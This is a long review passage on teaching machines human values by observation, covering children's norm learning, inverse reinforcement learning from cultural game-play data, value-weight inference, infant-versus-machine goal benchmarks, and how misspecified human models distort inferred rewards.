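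Three-year-olds seem to infer what people ought to do from what they do, despite the gap Gabriel describes between the two. In these experiments, the rules they inferred did not exist. A home assistant with the same tendency might see a family eat pancakes for dinner once and treat it as a household rule.

Children distinguish rules from preferences when somebody tells them which is which. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children gave up their own choice of item more often when told that another item was the convention than when told that someone preferred it. They did so even when the speaker was another child, so they weren't only obeying adults.

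By middle childhood, children can infer a neighbourhood's norms from how its residents behave, and adapt to those norms without adopting them as their own. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of a fictional neighbourhood whose residents either behaved well, for example by cleaning up graffiti, or behaved badly. Children who saw the bad version also expected residents to do bad things that the slides had not shown, such as keeping a neighbour's parcel. They gave a median of 5 out of 13 coins to a child from that neighbourhood, compared with 6 among children who saw the good version. Seeing the bad version did not change their views on what is acceptable or their willingness to help the experimenters afterwards.

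### The infants who gave away fruit

A study of much younger children inspired the machine experiment by Oliveira and colleagues. Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, tested 96 infants aged 19 months in Seattle. A man they had just met held up a piece of fruit and dropped it onto a tray he couldn't reach. For half the infants, he seemed to drop it by accident and stretched out his arm for it. For the other half, he tossed it there on purpose and left it. He never asked for it back.

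In the first experiment, 14 of 24 infants handed over fruit when the man reached for it, compared with 1 of 24 when he didn't reach. For the second, parents brought their infants in just before a meal or snack. These infants ate more of the fruit, but 9 of 24 still gave some to the man when he reached, and none of the other 24 gave any when he didn't. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit when he reached did so all four times.

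Barragan and colleagues also found that giving varied with family background. The share of trials in which infants gave fruit was about 14 percentage points higher for those with siblings. It was about 31 points higher for infants from Asian or Hispanic backgrounds, which psychologists have described as putting particular weight on a child's ties to others. Together the two factors accounted for 10% of the variation in giving.

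The second figure is weaker than it looks because the 31 points rest on a small group. Only four of the 96 infants were Asian and six were Hispanic or Latino, though some of the 14 multiracial infants may also have counted. Since infants were randomly assigned, about half of this group probably never saw the man reach for anything. The researchers did not collect data on income or education, or observe how the families behaved at home. Barragan and colleagues advise caution for several of these reasons and present the influence of child-rearing as speculation. A later University of Washington article, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), is less cautious and credits children raised in Latino American culture with "an extraordinary amount of generosity". The experiment is good evidence that many 19-month-olds will give food to a stranger, but it did not examine how they came to do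 so.

### What a child has that a plain algorithm lacks

A child has been hungry, cold and tired herself, so when someone reaches for food she already has an idea of why. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) describe a proposal that social understanding rests on noticing how other people's actions correspond to one's own. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may learn about effort partly by lifting their arms and keeping their balance. By contrast, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system has only the features its designers supply or its network finds in the data. A child's own experience can mislead her about other people, but Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that by 18 months children understand that people can find the same thing more or less rewarding.

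Children are also selective about whom they learn from. The four-year-olds who heard a puppet say "yuck" had a reason to ignore its choice of fruit. Schroeder and colleagues describe experiments in which children aged four to eight became more generous after watching two or three people share, but not after watching one person share several times. The simple Bayesian observer from the bread example gives each repeated gift as much weight as the first. That works for learning what one parent wants, but seeing several people do something is better evidence of a norm than seeing one person repeat it.

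Children also learn from being taught. Parents tell their daughter that the stove is dangerous and pull her hand away, rather than waiting for her to infer the danger from the fact that nobody touches it. Such correction teaches her what watching can't, because behaviour carries no information about the rewards of actions that never occur. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative version of IRL, in which the human has a reason to teach, captures part of this.

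Adults can also state a norm in words. Schroeder and colleagues summarise a study of children aged four to fifteen in six societies. In one video, a local adult called the generous choice "right" and the selfish choice "wrong". In a neutral version, the adult called both choices OK. Children in all six societies chose the generous option more often after the first video than after the neutral one. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger with age.

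### Watching, teaching and inheritance

Meltzoff, a psychologist who co-directs the University of Washington institute I-LABS, believes that watching matters most. In the institute's news item *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, Meltzoff describes children's values as more "caught" than "taught". Perhaps the best evidence comes from the three-year-olds who learned from a stranger at the next table and the children who inferred a neighbourhood's norms from slides, because nobody had taught either group the norm. But both experiments tested norms that children could pick up in minutes, and a value such as honesty may take years to learn.

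Later experiments with the lamp, described by Heimann and colleagues, give some support to the view that teaching deserves more weight. Infants copied the head touch most when the adult spoke to them and looked at them, and much less when they just happened to see it. One theory, natural pedagogy, explains this by proposing that children are especially ready to draw general lessons from adults who address them directly. Timing may also support this view. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, differences between societies in how children share begin to widen at around seven to ten, soon after stated norms start to affect behaviour. If watching were enough, one might expect the differences to show earlier, although younger children may know the local norm and not want to share.

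The case for inherited dispositions rests on abilities that appear very early. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites evidence that infants as young as three months expect people to take a direct path to a goal. Newborns may also imitate other people. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a fairly large average effect, but the results varied a lot, and none of 13 differences in method explained why.

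An inborn preference for kind characters in infants looks less likely than it once did. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* lists several attempts to repeat such findings that failed or gave mixed results. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reported a large test across many laboratories, in which about 49% of infants chose the helper, no better than chance. Building this supposed preference into a machine would therefore rest on doubtful evidence, whereas an expectation that people avoid needless effort has better support.

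Parents who share a lot set an example, but they also tend to praise sharing and they pass on their genes, so it is hard to tell which of these influences leads their children to share. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that children in a Tanzanian foraging society shared more as they grew older, which could reflect learning, maturation or both. Random assignment is more informative because family background doesn't determine which children get the experience being studied. Schroeder and colleagues cite one study in which children randomly assigned to a preschool preferred more equal divisions years later, and another in which a mentoring programme made children more helpful, with the effect still present after two years. Experience evidently changes how children treat others. But teachers and mentors set an example, explain and correct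 all at once, so these studies can't show how much the children learned by watching.

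## Machines that learned values by watching people

In the University of Washington study, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a value from a few minutes of other people's behaviour. The value was willingness to give something up to help someone else, and the people were two groups of adults playing a video game.

### Onions in two kitchens

The researchers simplified *Overcooked*, a game in which players cook against the clock. Two cooks work in neighbouring kitchens. Each puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens. This takes time that the left-hand cook could have spent making soup, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

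The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. The other cook was always a computer program, but the players didn't know this. When it was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Oliveira and colleagues expected Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players shared 0.14. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in later rounds were not. Individuals varied much more than the groups did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, each more than twice the gap between the averages.

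In the second round, a random half of the players got a partner that passed them onions. These players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. Because the partners were assigned at random, this result is the study's best evidence about what makes people share. It also shows that the first round is an unreliable measure of a lasting value, since a minute of help was enough to change how people played. The players may have valued returning favours all along but had no favour to return in the first round.

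### What the machine learned

The machine learned only from the first round. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it on the bridge or in the pot. Players shared the onion in 476 of them. The researchers described each moment with 18 numbers, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other player had an onion. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward.

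They trained the network separately on the Latino traces and the White traces, using a deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained one reward function on sharing alone and one on cooking alone.

Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for having onions in one's own pot, which is the point of the game. They differed in how much they rewarded the other cook having an onion. If an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

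To compare whole reward functions, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion / average reward per step when cooking with it

The ratio was lowest for the reward function trained on cooking alone and increased in order for the White, Latino and sharing-only functions. Even the cooking-only function had a ratio above zero, because both courses of action include rewarded steps such as holding an onion. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking the reward functions, but it isn't a count of onions given away.

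The researchers then moved the onions, counters and starting positions to create six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. This is a modest advantage over copying, since the same 18 numbers describe every kitchen.

### From onions to money

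The last test used money instead of onions. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. At each step, both pay an expense of 1 or 2 units, and the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Every six to ten steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. On average, the first agent's income just covers its expenses, while the poorer agent's income covers about a fifth of its own.

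The cooking data didn't involve money, so the researchers linked the two tasks by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". They carried over the learned rewards, added a penalty for running out of money, and trained agents on the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent with the Latino reward function donated more often than the one with the White reward function. It still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the game or changed the expenses.

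That result was close to guaranteed. The two agents differed only in how much reward they got when the other agent had money, and a larger reward makes donating more worthwhile. The researchers themselves did the difficult step, which was recognising that onions and money are alike in the relevant way.

No people played the donation game, so it is also unclear whether the agents predicted human behaviour correctly. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this. They cite research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how people play a single game, a number learned from a game with onions may not apply to a game with money.

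### Did the players reveal a value?

The 0.27 and 0.08 may not accurately measure how much each group values helping, because several other things could have made the groups play differently.

One complication is gender. Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women, and that this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. The cultural difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But they trained the reward functions on the unadjusted traces, so the learned rewards include any effect of the gender mix.

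Skill is another possible cause. A practised player can reach the bridge and get back to the stove with less effort than a beginner, so helping is easier for them. Skill also affects the measure of sharing. The score is 0.5 for a player who shares one onion and delivers two soups, but 0.25 for a faster player who shares one onion and delivers four soups.

Players may also have held different beliefs about the other cook. Someone who suspected that it was a program had little reason to help, and the researchers didn't ask players what they believed. Finally, everyone received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered a player's score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

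Watching the same people under different conditions would help separate these explanations. If the players had also cooked in kitchens where helping was easier or harder, the researchers could have seen how much effort each person would make to help. They built such kitchens but used them only to test the machine's reward functions, and all the training data came from one side of one kitchen.

Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington's news service that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there, and that the approach should scale with more varied data. The experiment shows that IRL can turn a group's average play into a few readable numbers. But a home assistant serves one family, and individuals within each group differed so much that an assistant relying on the group average would often be wrong about that family's members.

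### Learning several values and their weights

Most decisions in a household involve more than one value. A father choosing between a quick dinner and a healthy one weighs time against health, and another father may weigh them differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the task of learning an agent's values into two steps. The first is to learn what each named value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding. The second is to learn how much weight a particular agent gives to each value, with weights that add up to 1.

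The grounding comes from comparing two courses of action and judging how much better one serves the value in question. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one test, firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table gives one example of each:

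| | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: professionalism, proximity | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 |
| Driver: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |

The method recovered the firefighter's weights almost exactly. For the driver, it found weights that reproduced the chosen routes perfectly but included a concern for the environment that the driver didn't have. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry chooses much the same routes as one who cares about emissions. The wrong weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes. The error would matter more in a city where the fastest road burned the most fuel.

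Real people's values would be harder to infer. The simulated agents chose exactly as the method assumed, based only on the named values. The researchers also gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy instead of a limited record of trips. They assumed that everyone agrees on what the values mean, which they acknowledge may not hold in a multicultural society.

A companion study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used choices by real people. The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed three values, which were saving time, saving money and comfort. Their algorithm sorted the travellers into groups and fitted one set of weights to each group. The model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices with a single set of weights for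 everyone, and 84.5% with three groups. About 262 travellers fell into a group that put nearly all the weight on comfort, 88 into one that mainly wanted to save time, and 38 into one that mainly wanted to save money.

The gain from grouping people was small, and the labels should be interpreted with caution. The researchers defined a comfortable route as one with fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter interval, so the algorithm could classify either as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that it classified them in whatever way best fit the choices, which may explain why comfort got almost all the weight when there was only one group.

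The groups may also reflect people's circumstances more than their values. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that wanted to save time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. The same people might care much less about saving time when they are on holiday. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the approach from single choices to sequences of actions, again with one fixed set of weights for each agent.

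### Inferring values from other values

People have many preferences that they never get a chance to show. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who has never met a scorpion but still values not having one in his bedroom. No record of his behaviour contains this preference, but a stranger who knows that scorpions sting can guess it by assuming that the man wants to stay healthy.

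The proposal is to have machines make the same kind of inference. Some outcomes matter to people in themselves, and others matter because of what they lead to. The value of an outcome o is then:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't occur, according to the person's own beliefs.

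Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact of being vaccinated is then (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6. If she also dislikes needles enough to make r equal to −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her, and she will probably get the injection. If she believes the vaccine doesn't work, its impact is zero and she won't get it. Someone who sees Miriam at the clinic can also reason from her action to her values, guessing that she wants to avoid flu and would therefore rather not sit next to a coughing passenger.

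Ordinary IRL can already allow for someone doing one thing to get another, such as a girl eating her peas to get pudding. Contrary to this account, it need not infer from Miriam's choice that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The criticism does apply when the observer's description of the world leaves out the flu, or when the person's beliefs about consequences differ from the observer's. Another fair criticism is that a list of the outcomes someone prefers leaves out their reasons, which an observer needs when something new comes up.

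The home assistant may never see the parents react to their daughter holding a firework, but with this approach it could infer their reaction from the trouble they take to keep her away from the stove. The approach would help less with questions such as whether they want her to know that her grandmother is ill, because their wish to be honest conflicts with their wish to protect her.

The method also requires information about what people believe, and de Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do when a value is based on a mistaken belief. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. The proposal includes no experiment, so it is unknown how well the method would work on real people.

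### Machines and eleven-month-olds

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether machines make the same basic inferences about goals as infants. It uses short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. The machine first sees eight videos of a shape behaving consistently, for example always going to the same one of two objects. It then sees one ending that fits this behaviour and one that doesn't. It gets a point if it rates the fitting ending as less surprising, so guessing would score 50%.

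In the preference task, the two objects swap places before the final video. A shape that wants a particular object should go to that object's new location. Three neural networks scored between 26% and 48%. The lowest-scoring one had learned the location the shape went to instead of the object it wanted, and the other two tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object. All three had trained on tens of thousands of similar animations.

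In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then showed the animations to 58 eleven-month-olds over Zoom, in 288 sessions. The infants looked longer when a shape went to a new object, and when a shape that had been taking efficient paths took a needless detour. They showed no clear expectation on the other four tasks. The networks' pattern of surprise differed so much from the infants' that a model with no surprise at anything would have matched the infants better.

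A system built around the Boltzmann rule did far better. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gave each shape its own preferences and its own β, and had the system update both after every video. An ending counts as surprising if it sharply changes the system's estimate of the shape's goal or efficiency, or if the system can't explain the movement at all. The table compares the results:

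| Task | Neural networks | Bayesian model | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes prefer objects, not places | 26–48% | 99.7% | Clear expectation |
| Different shapes have different preferences | 48–50% | 99.2% | No clear expectation |
| A blocked goal leads to a new one | 74–82% | 99.7% | No clear expectation |
| Shapes take efficient paths, unless they have shown otherwise | 83–89% | 96.0% | Clear only for shapes that had been efficient |
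| Shapes use tools only when they need them | 67–80% | 98.5% | No clear expectation |

The Bayesian model had large advantages because its designers gave it the position of everything, the ways shapes could move and how much effort each move took, while the networks had to work from the animations. Its success shows that the right assumptions about goals and effort make these tasks easy, but it doesn't show how a machine could learn those assumptions by watching.

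A score near 100% also poorly matches how the infants performed. The benchmark's designers based its tasks on earlier experiments, often with richer displays, in which infants succeeded. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have failed the tool task because they had never handled the tool and couldn't tell what it did. The Bayesian model therefore comes closer to a theory of what infants understand than to a description of what these infants did.

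By 2022, the Bayesian results already left little room for improvement. Researchers have since tried other neural networks on such tasks. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites such work from 2023 and 2024, along with a newer benchmark that also covers belief and social affiliation. The three networks from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

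### Language models as observers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that they have to build the model by hand, which becomes harder as the setting becomes more realistic. A family kitchen, where people talk, change their minds and do three things at once, is harder to model than a grid with a few shapes and walls. Oliveira and colleagues faced a similar limit when they chose the 18 numbers and connected onions to money themselves.

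Language models could take over some of this work. *AutoToM* (2025) uses written instructions to extract a character's actions from a story, as input to a formal model of the character's mind. Moving to a room counts as an action, for example, but being in it doesn't. The instructions also forbid adding actions that the text doesn't state, a sensible precaution because an invented action could lead to a wrong inference about what the character wants. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) also uses language to construct models of rational agents as needed. *IntentVLM* (2026) uses models that process both video and language to recognise people's intentions, without limiting the answer to a fixed list.

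The usual tests of such systems measure something narrower than value learning. Of the tests *AutoToM* lists, ToMi has 1,000 text items, mainly about what characters believe and remember, and Hi-ToM has 200 about what characters think others believe. MuMA-ToM has 900 items with text and video, including questions about people's social goals. All three are multiple choice, so the model only has to pick from the explanations it is given. A home assistant watching a father turn off the light after two bedtime stories would have to come up with possible explanations itself, such as that he thinks his daughter needs sleep, wants to keep to a rule, or wants an hour on the sofa.

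## What the methods assume about people, and the cost of being wrong

Every model of human behaviour simplifies people, whether a researcher wrote it as a formula or a language model generated it from a description. When a simplification is wrong, the observer tends to mistake the resulting error for a preference.

The standard model makes seven assumptions, and ordinary adults violate all of them. In the table, the forgotten passwords, the closed café and the postponed paper come from a 2017 post by Steinhardt and Evans that discusses such failures. The peanuts come from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020).

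| Assumption | A case where it fails | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People choose nearly optimally, apart from random slips | A woman keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them | She likes resetting passwords |
| They know about all the options the observer has in mind | A shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper pack | He likes flashy packaging and high prices |
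| Their beliefs are correct | A man walks to a café that has already closed | He wanted a walk |
| They look far ahead | A guest accepts a second glass of wine without thinking about the drive home, then has to pay for a taxi | The wine was worth the taxi fare to her |
| They discount the future consistently | A woman puts off an important paper until the last day | She doesn't care about the paper |
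| Their wants stay the same | A man eats meat every day until June and none afterwards | He is indifferent to meat |
| The observer sees what they saw | A father who has read the forecast takes an umbrella on a sunny morning | He likes carrying an umbrella |

The Boltzmann rule allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over time, but not for mistakes that someone makes every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

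Researchers have modelled several such biases, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the models it reviews still assume a person's policy is fixed over time, which excludes anyone who is still learning.

An observer that works from video must also decide which movements count as choices. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but software that labels it "hitting" and passes it on as an action already treats it as evidence of those values.

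### Procrastination and doughnuts

Someone with a constant discount factor γ who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will still prefer to wait for the $110 when day 30 arrives. Many people would take the $100 instead. Hyperbolic discounting models this switch by dividing each reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two payments were worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the later one looked better.

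Steinhardt and Evans calculated what an observer would infer about a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Writing takes her 1 unit of effort, and the observer has to estimate how much finishing is worth to her. A consistent planner would write the paper on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. After six days, an observer that assumed she planned consistently, with some random noise, was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote the paper on day nine, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the observer could explain her behaviour only as mostly noise. An observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort.

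Evans and colleagues built a model that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a diner went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because someone who prefers the café from a distance may give in when passing the doughnut shop. That is only slightly better than even, which seems reasonable given only three observations.

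The researchers also asked 120 people to explain a diner's route after showing them earlier trips to the café. When she set off towards the café but stopped for doughnuts, people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. When she took a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop, they favoured avoiding temptation. These judgements suggest that the observer reasons somewhat as people do, but they don't show that either is right, because the diner was a figure on a map with no real preferences. If the longer route passed a noodle shop, she might also have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed.

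Checking an observer's predictions won't reliably expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer that thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. One that understands the goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it could easily predict less accurately.

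### How errors in the human model grow

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In both, the model's error is its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match.

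The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any recorded behaviour and any margin, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the human model in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible within the range of candidate rewards.

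For example, an assistant sees a father set a dimmer switch once, to 70%, and infers that he likes bright rooms. But suppose that if he liked the dark, he would be oddly drawn to a tiny stretch of the dial around 70%, making him a billion times more likely to choose a point there than the model predicts. If that stretch is narrow enough, the model still predicts his overall behaviour almost exactly. Yet a liking for the dark now explains the 70% setting far better than a liking for bright rooms does. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer recorded.

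The encouraging result puts a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The average covers the situations that the person actually gets into. If a better human model halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error also halves. Two conditions have to hold:

1. A single reward function must fit the data best.
2. For both the person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. This means that it curves downwards everywhere, by at least an amount set by c.

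Roughly, the second condition means that as a reward rises, an action that has lost favour can't regain it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them switch to vanilla. The odd attraction to one point on the dimmer breaks this condition, but so does a simple navigation problem that the researchers found. They warn that relying on the limit when the condition fails could lead to a very bad inference without anyone knowing it.

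The first condition is also demanding, since many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this ambiguity into account and reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that none of the three most common human models is robust to even a slight error about the discount factor or the effects of actions.

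Suppose a father packs lunch boxes at night to have a calm morning, and his behaviour shows that packing is worth 1 unit more to him than not packing. If the assistant assumes that his discount factor, γ, is 0.9, rewards of −8 for packing and 10 for the morning fit, because −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. Rewards of −179 and 200 also fit. But if his real discount factor is 0.89, the second pair gives −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, which implies that he should leave the boxes unpacked. With larger rewards, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect. The risk depends on which of the fitting rewards the assistant picks, and a prior that favours small rewards should reduce it.

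Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that even very mild errors in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a similar reward. The limit Hong and colleagues derived for short-sighted people also weakens when people look far ahead, because it includes a factor of 1 / [(1 − assumed γ)(1 − true γ)], which is 100 when both discount factors are about 0.9 and 10,000 when both are about 0.99.

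A wrong rationality parameter is usually less serious, because within limits it only rescales the inferred reward, as Villin and colleagues show.

Hong and colleagues tested their encouraging result on simulated people who overestimated their control over events, cared too little about the future or had not finished learning the task. In each case, a small divergence led to a small error in the reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so their flights were misleading about where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of the players' behaviour into the human model, the error in the reward fell.

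This evidence is reassuring but limited. The behaviour attributed to the players came from a program trained to copy all ten people at once, and the reward was a single number. The human model also improved by moving directly towards the correct answer, which requires already knowing that answer.

### Learning more from a short-sighted walker

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased behaviour can reveal more about what people want than perfectly rational behaviour, as long as the observer models the bias correctly.

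One example is a walker on an icy grid with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4, and the walker has to go around the hole to reach it. The smaller, closer one is worth either 1 or 0, and the observer wants to know which. A rational walker goes for the larger reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the smaller one from the route. A short-sighted walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the closer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so the observer can infer its value from the route.

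The same kind of walker would mislead an observer that assumed Boltzmann choice. A walker who looks four steps ahead or fewer never takes the larger, more distant reward into account. When that walker chooses the closer reward, the observer would infer that the two are similar in value, because a far-sighted walker would usually choose the closer one only if it was worth nearly as much.

Even random errors can help an observer judge how strong a preference is. A parent who never made mistakes and cared more about the child eating than about eating themselves would give the child the last slice of bread every morning, so an observer couldn't tell whether they cared slightly more or far more.

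Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer could in effect narrow the four possibilities to two.

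In 20 randomly generated problems, wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did much more harm than the biases themselves. It could leave the observer worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But an observer that knew the type of bias and not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice, as did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The observer needed a precise model of the bias only to learn more than a rational person would reveal.

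This study used only simulated people, because nobody knows real people's true rewards well enough to check an inference against them. The main comparison used each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference harder. For a household, the more useful finding is probably that a rough model of the right bias works better than the standard assumption.

### Options the person never had

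To apply the Boltzmann rule, the observer needs a list of the available actions. Freedman and colleagues call an error in this list choice-set misspecification. If the list includes an option that the person didn't have or didn't notice, the observer treats it as one the person rejected.

Suppose the shopper noticed only the expensive peanuts. He would have bought them whatever his tastes, so his purchase is no evidence of what he likes. But with every shopping trip, an observer that wrongly assumes he compared two packs will become more confident that he likes flashy packaging, as it did about the parent with every gift of bread.

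The researchers simulated people and robots on grids containing lava, and gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes. They then measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. A negative loss means the error happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Robot's list, compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shorter | 0.04 |
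| Yes | Longer | −0.04 |
| Yes | Each includes routes the other lacks | −0.001 |
| No | Longer | 0.23 |
| No | Each includes routes the other lacks | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot often behaved the same way despite its mistaken belief. A few very bad cases, one with a loss of nearly 25, account for the high average in the last row.

A father stops at a petrol station late at night and finds only two sandwiches, one stale and one staler. He buys the less stale one. An assistant that doesn't know about the other sandwich, and thinks he could have had anything from the supermarket, would think he had chosen the worst food on offer and conclude that he likes stale bread. In the simulations, a robot making this type of error concluded that a person who was trying to avoid lava and long routes wanted as much of both as possible.

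Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when in doubt. A longer list would include the staler sandwich, so the assistant could at least infer that the father had avoided something worse. It wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the problem is an extra option on the list. They also propose that the robot check its list with the person. If someone chooses an option that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its list is wrong and should fall back on some safe behaviour.

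### Estimating the bias as well as the reward

Recent methods try to estimate the part of the human model that fails. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate people's biases from what they want, so each method has to rely on a further assumption.

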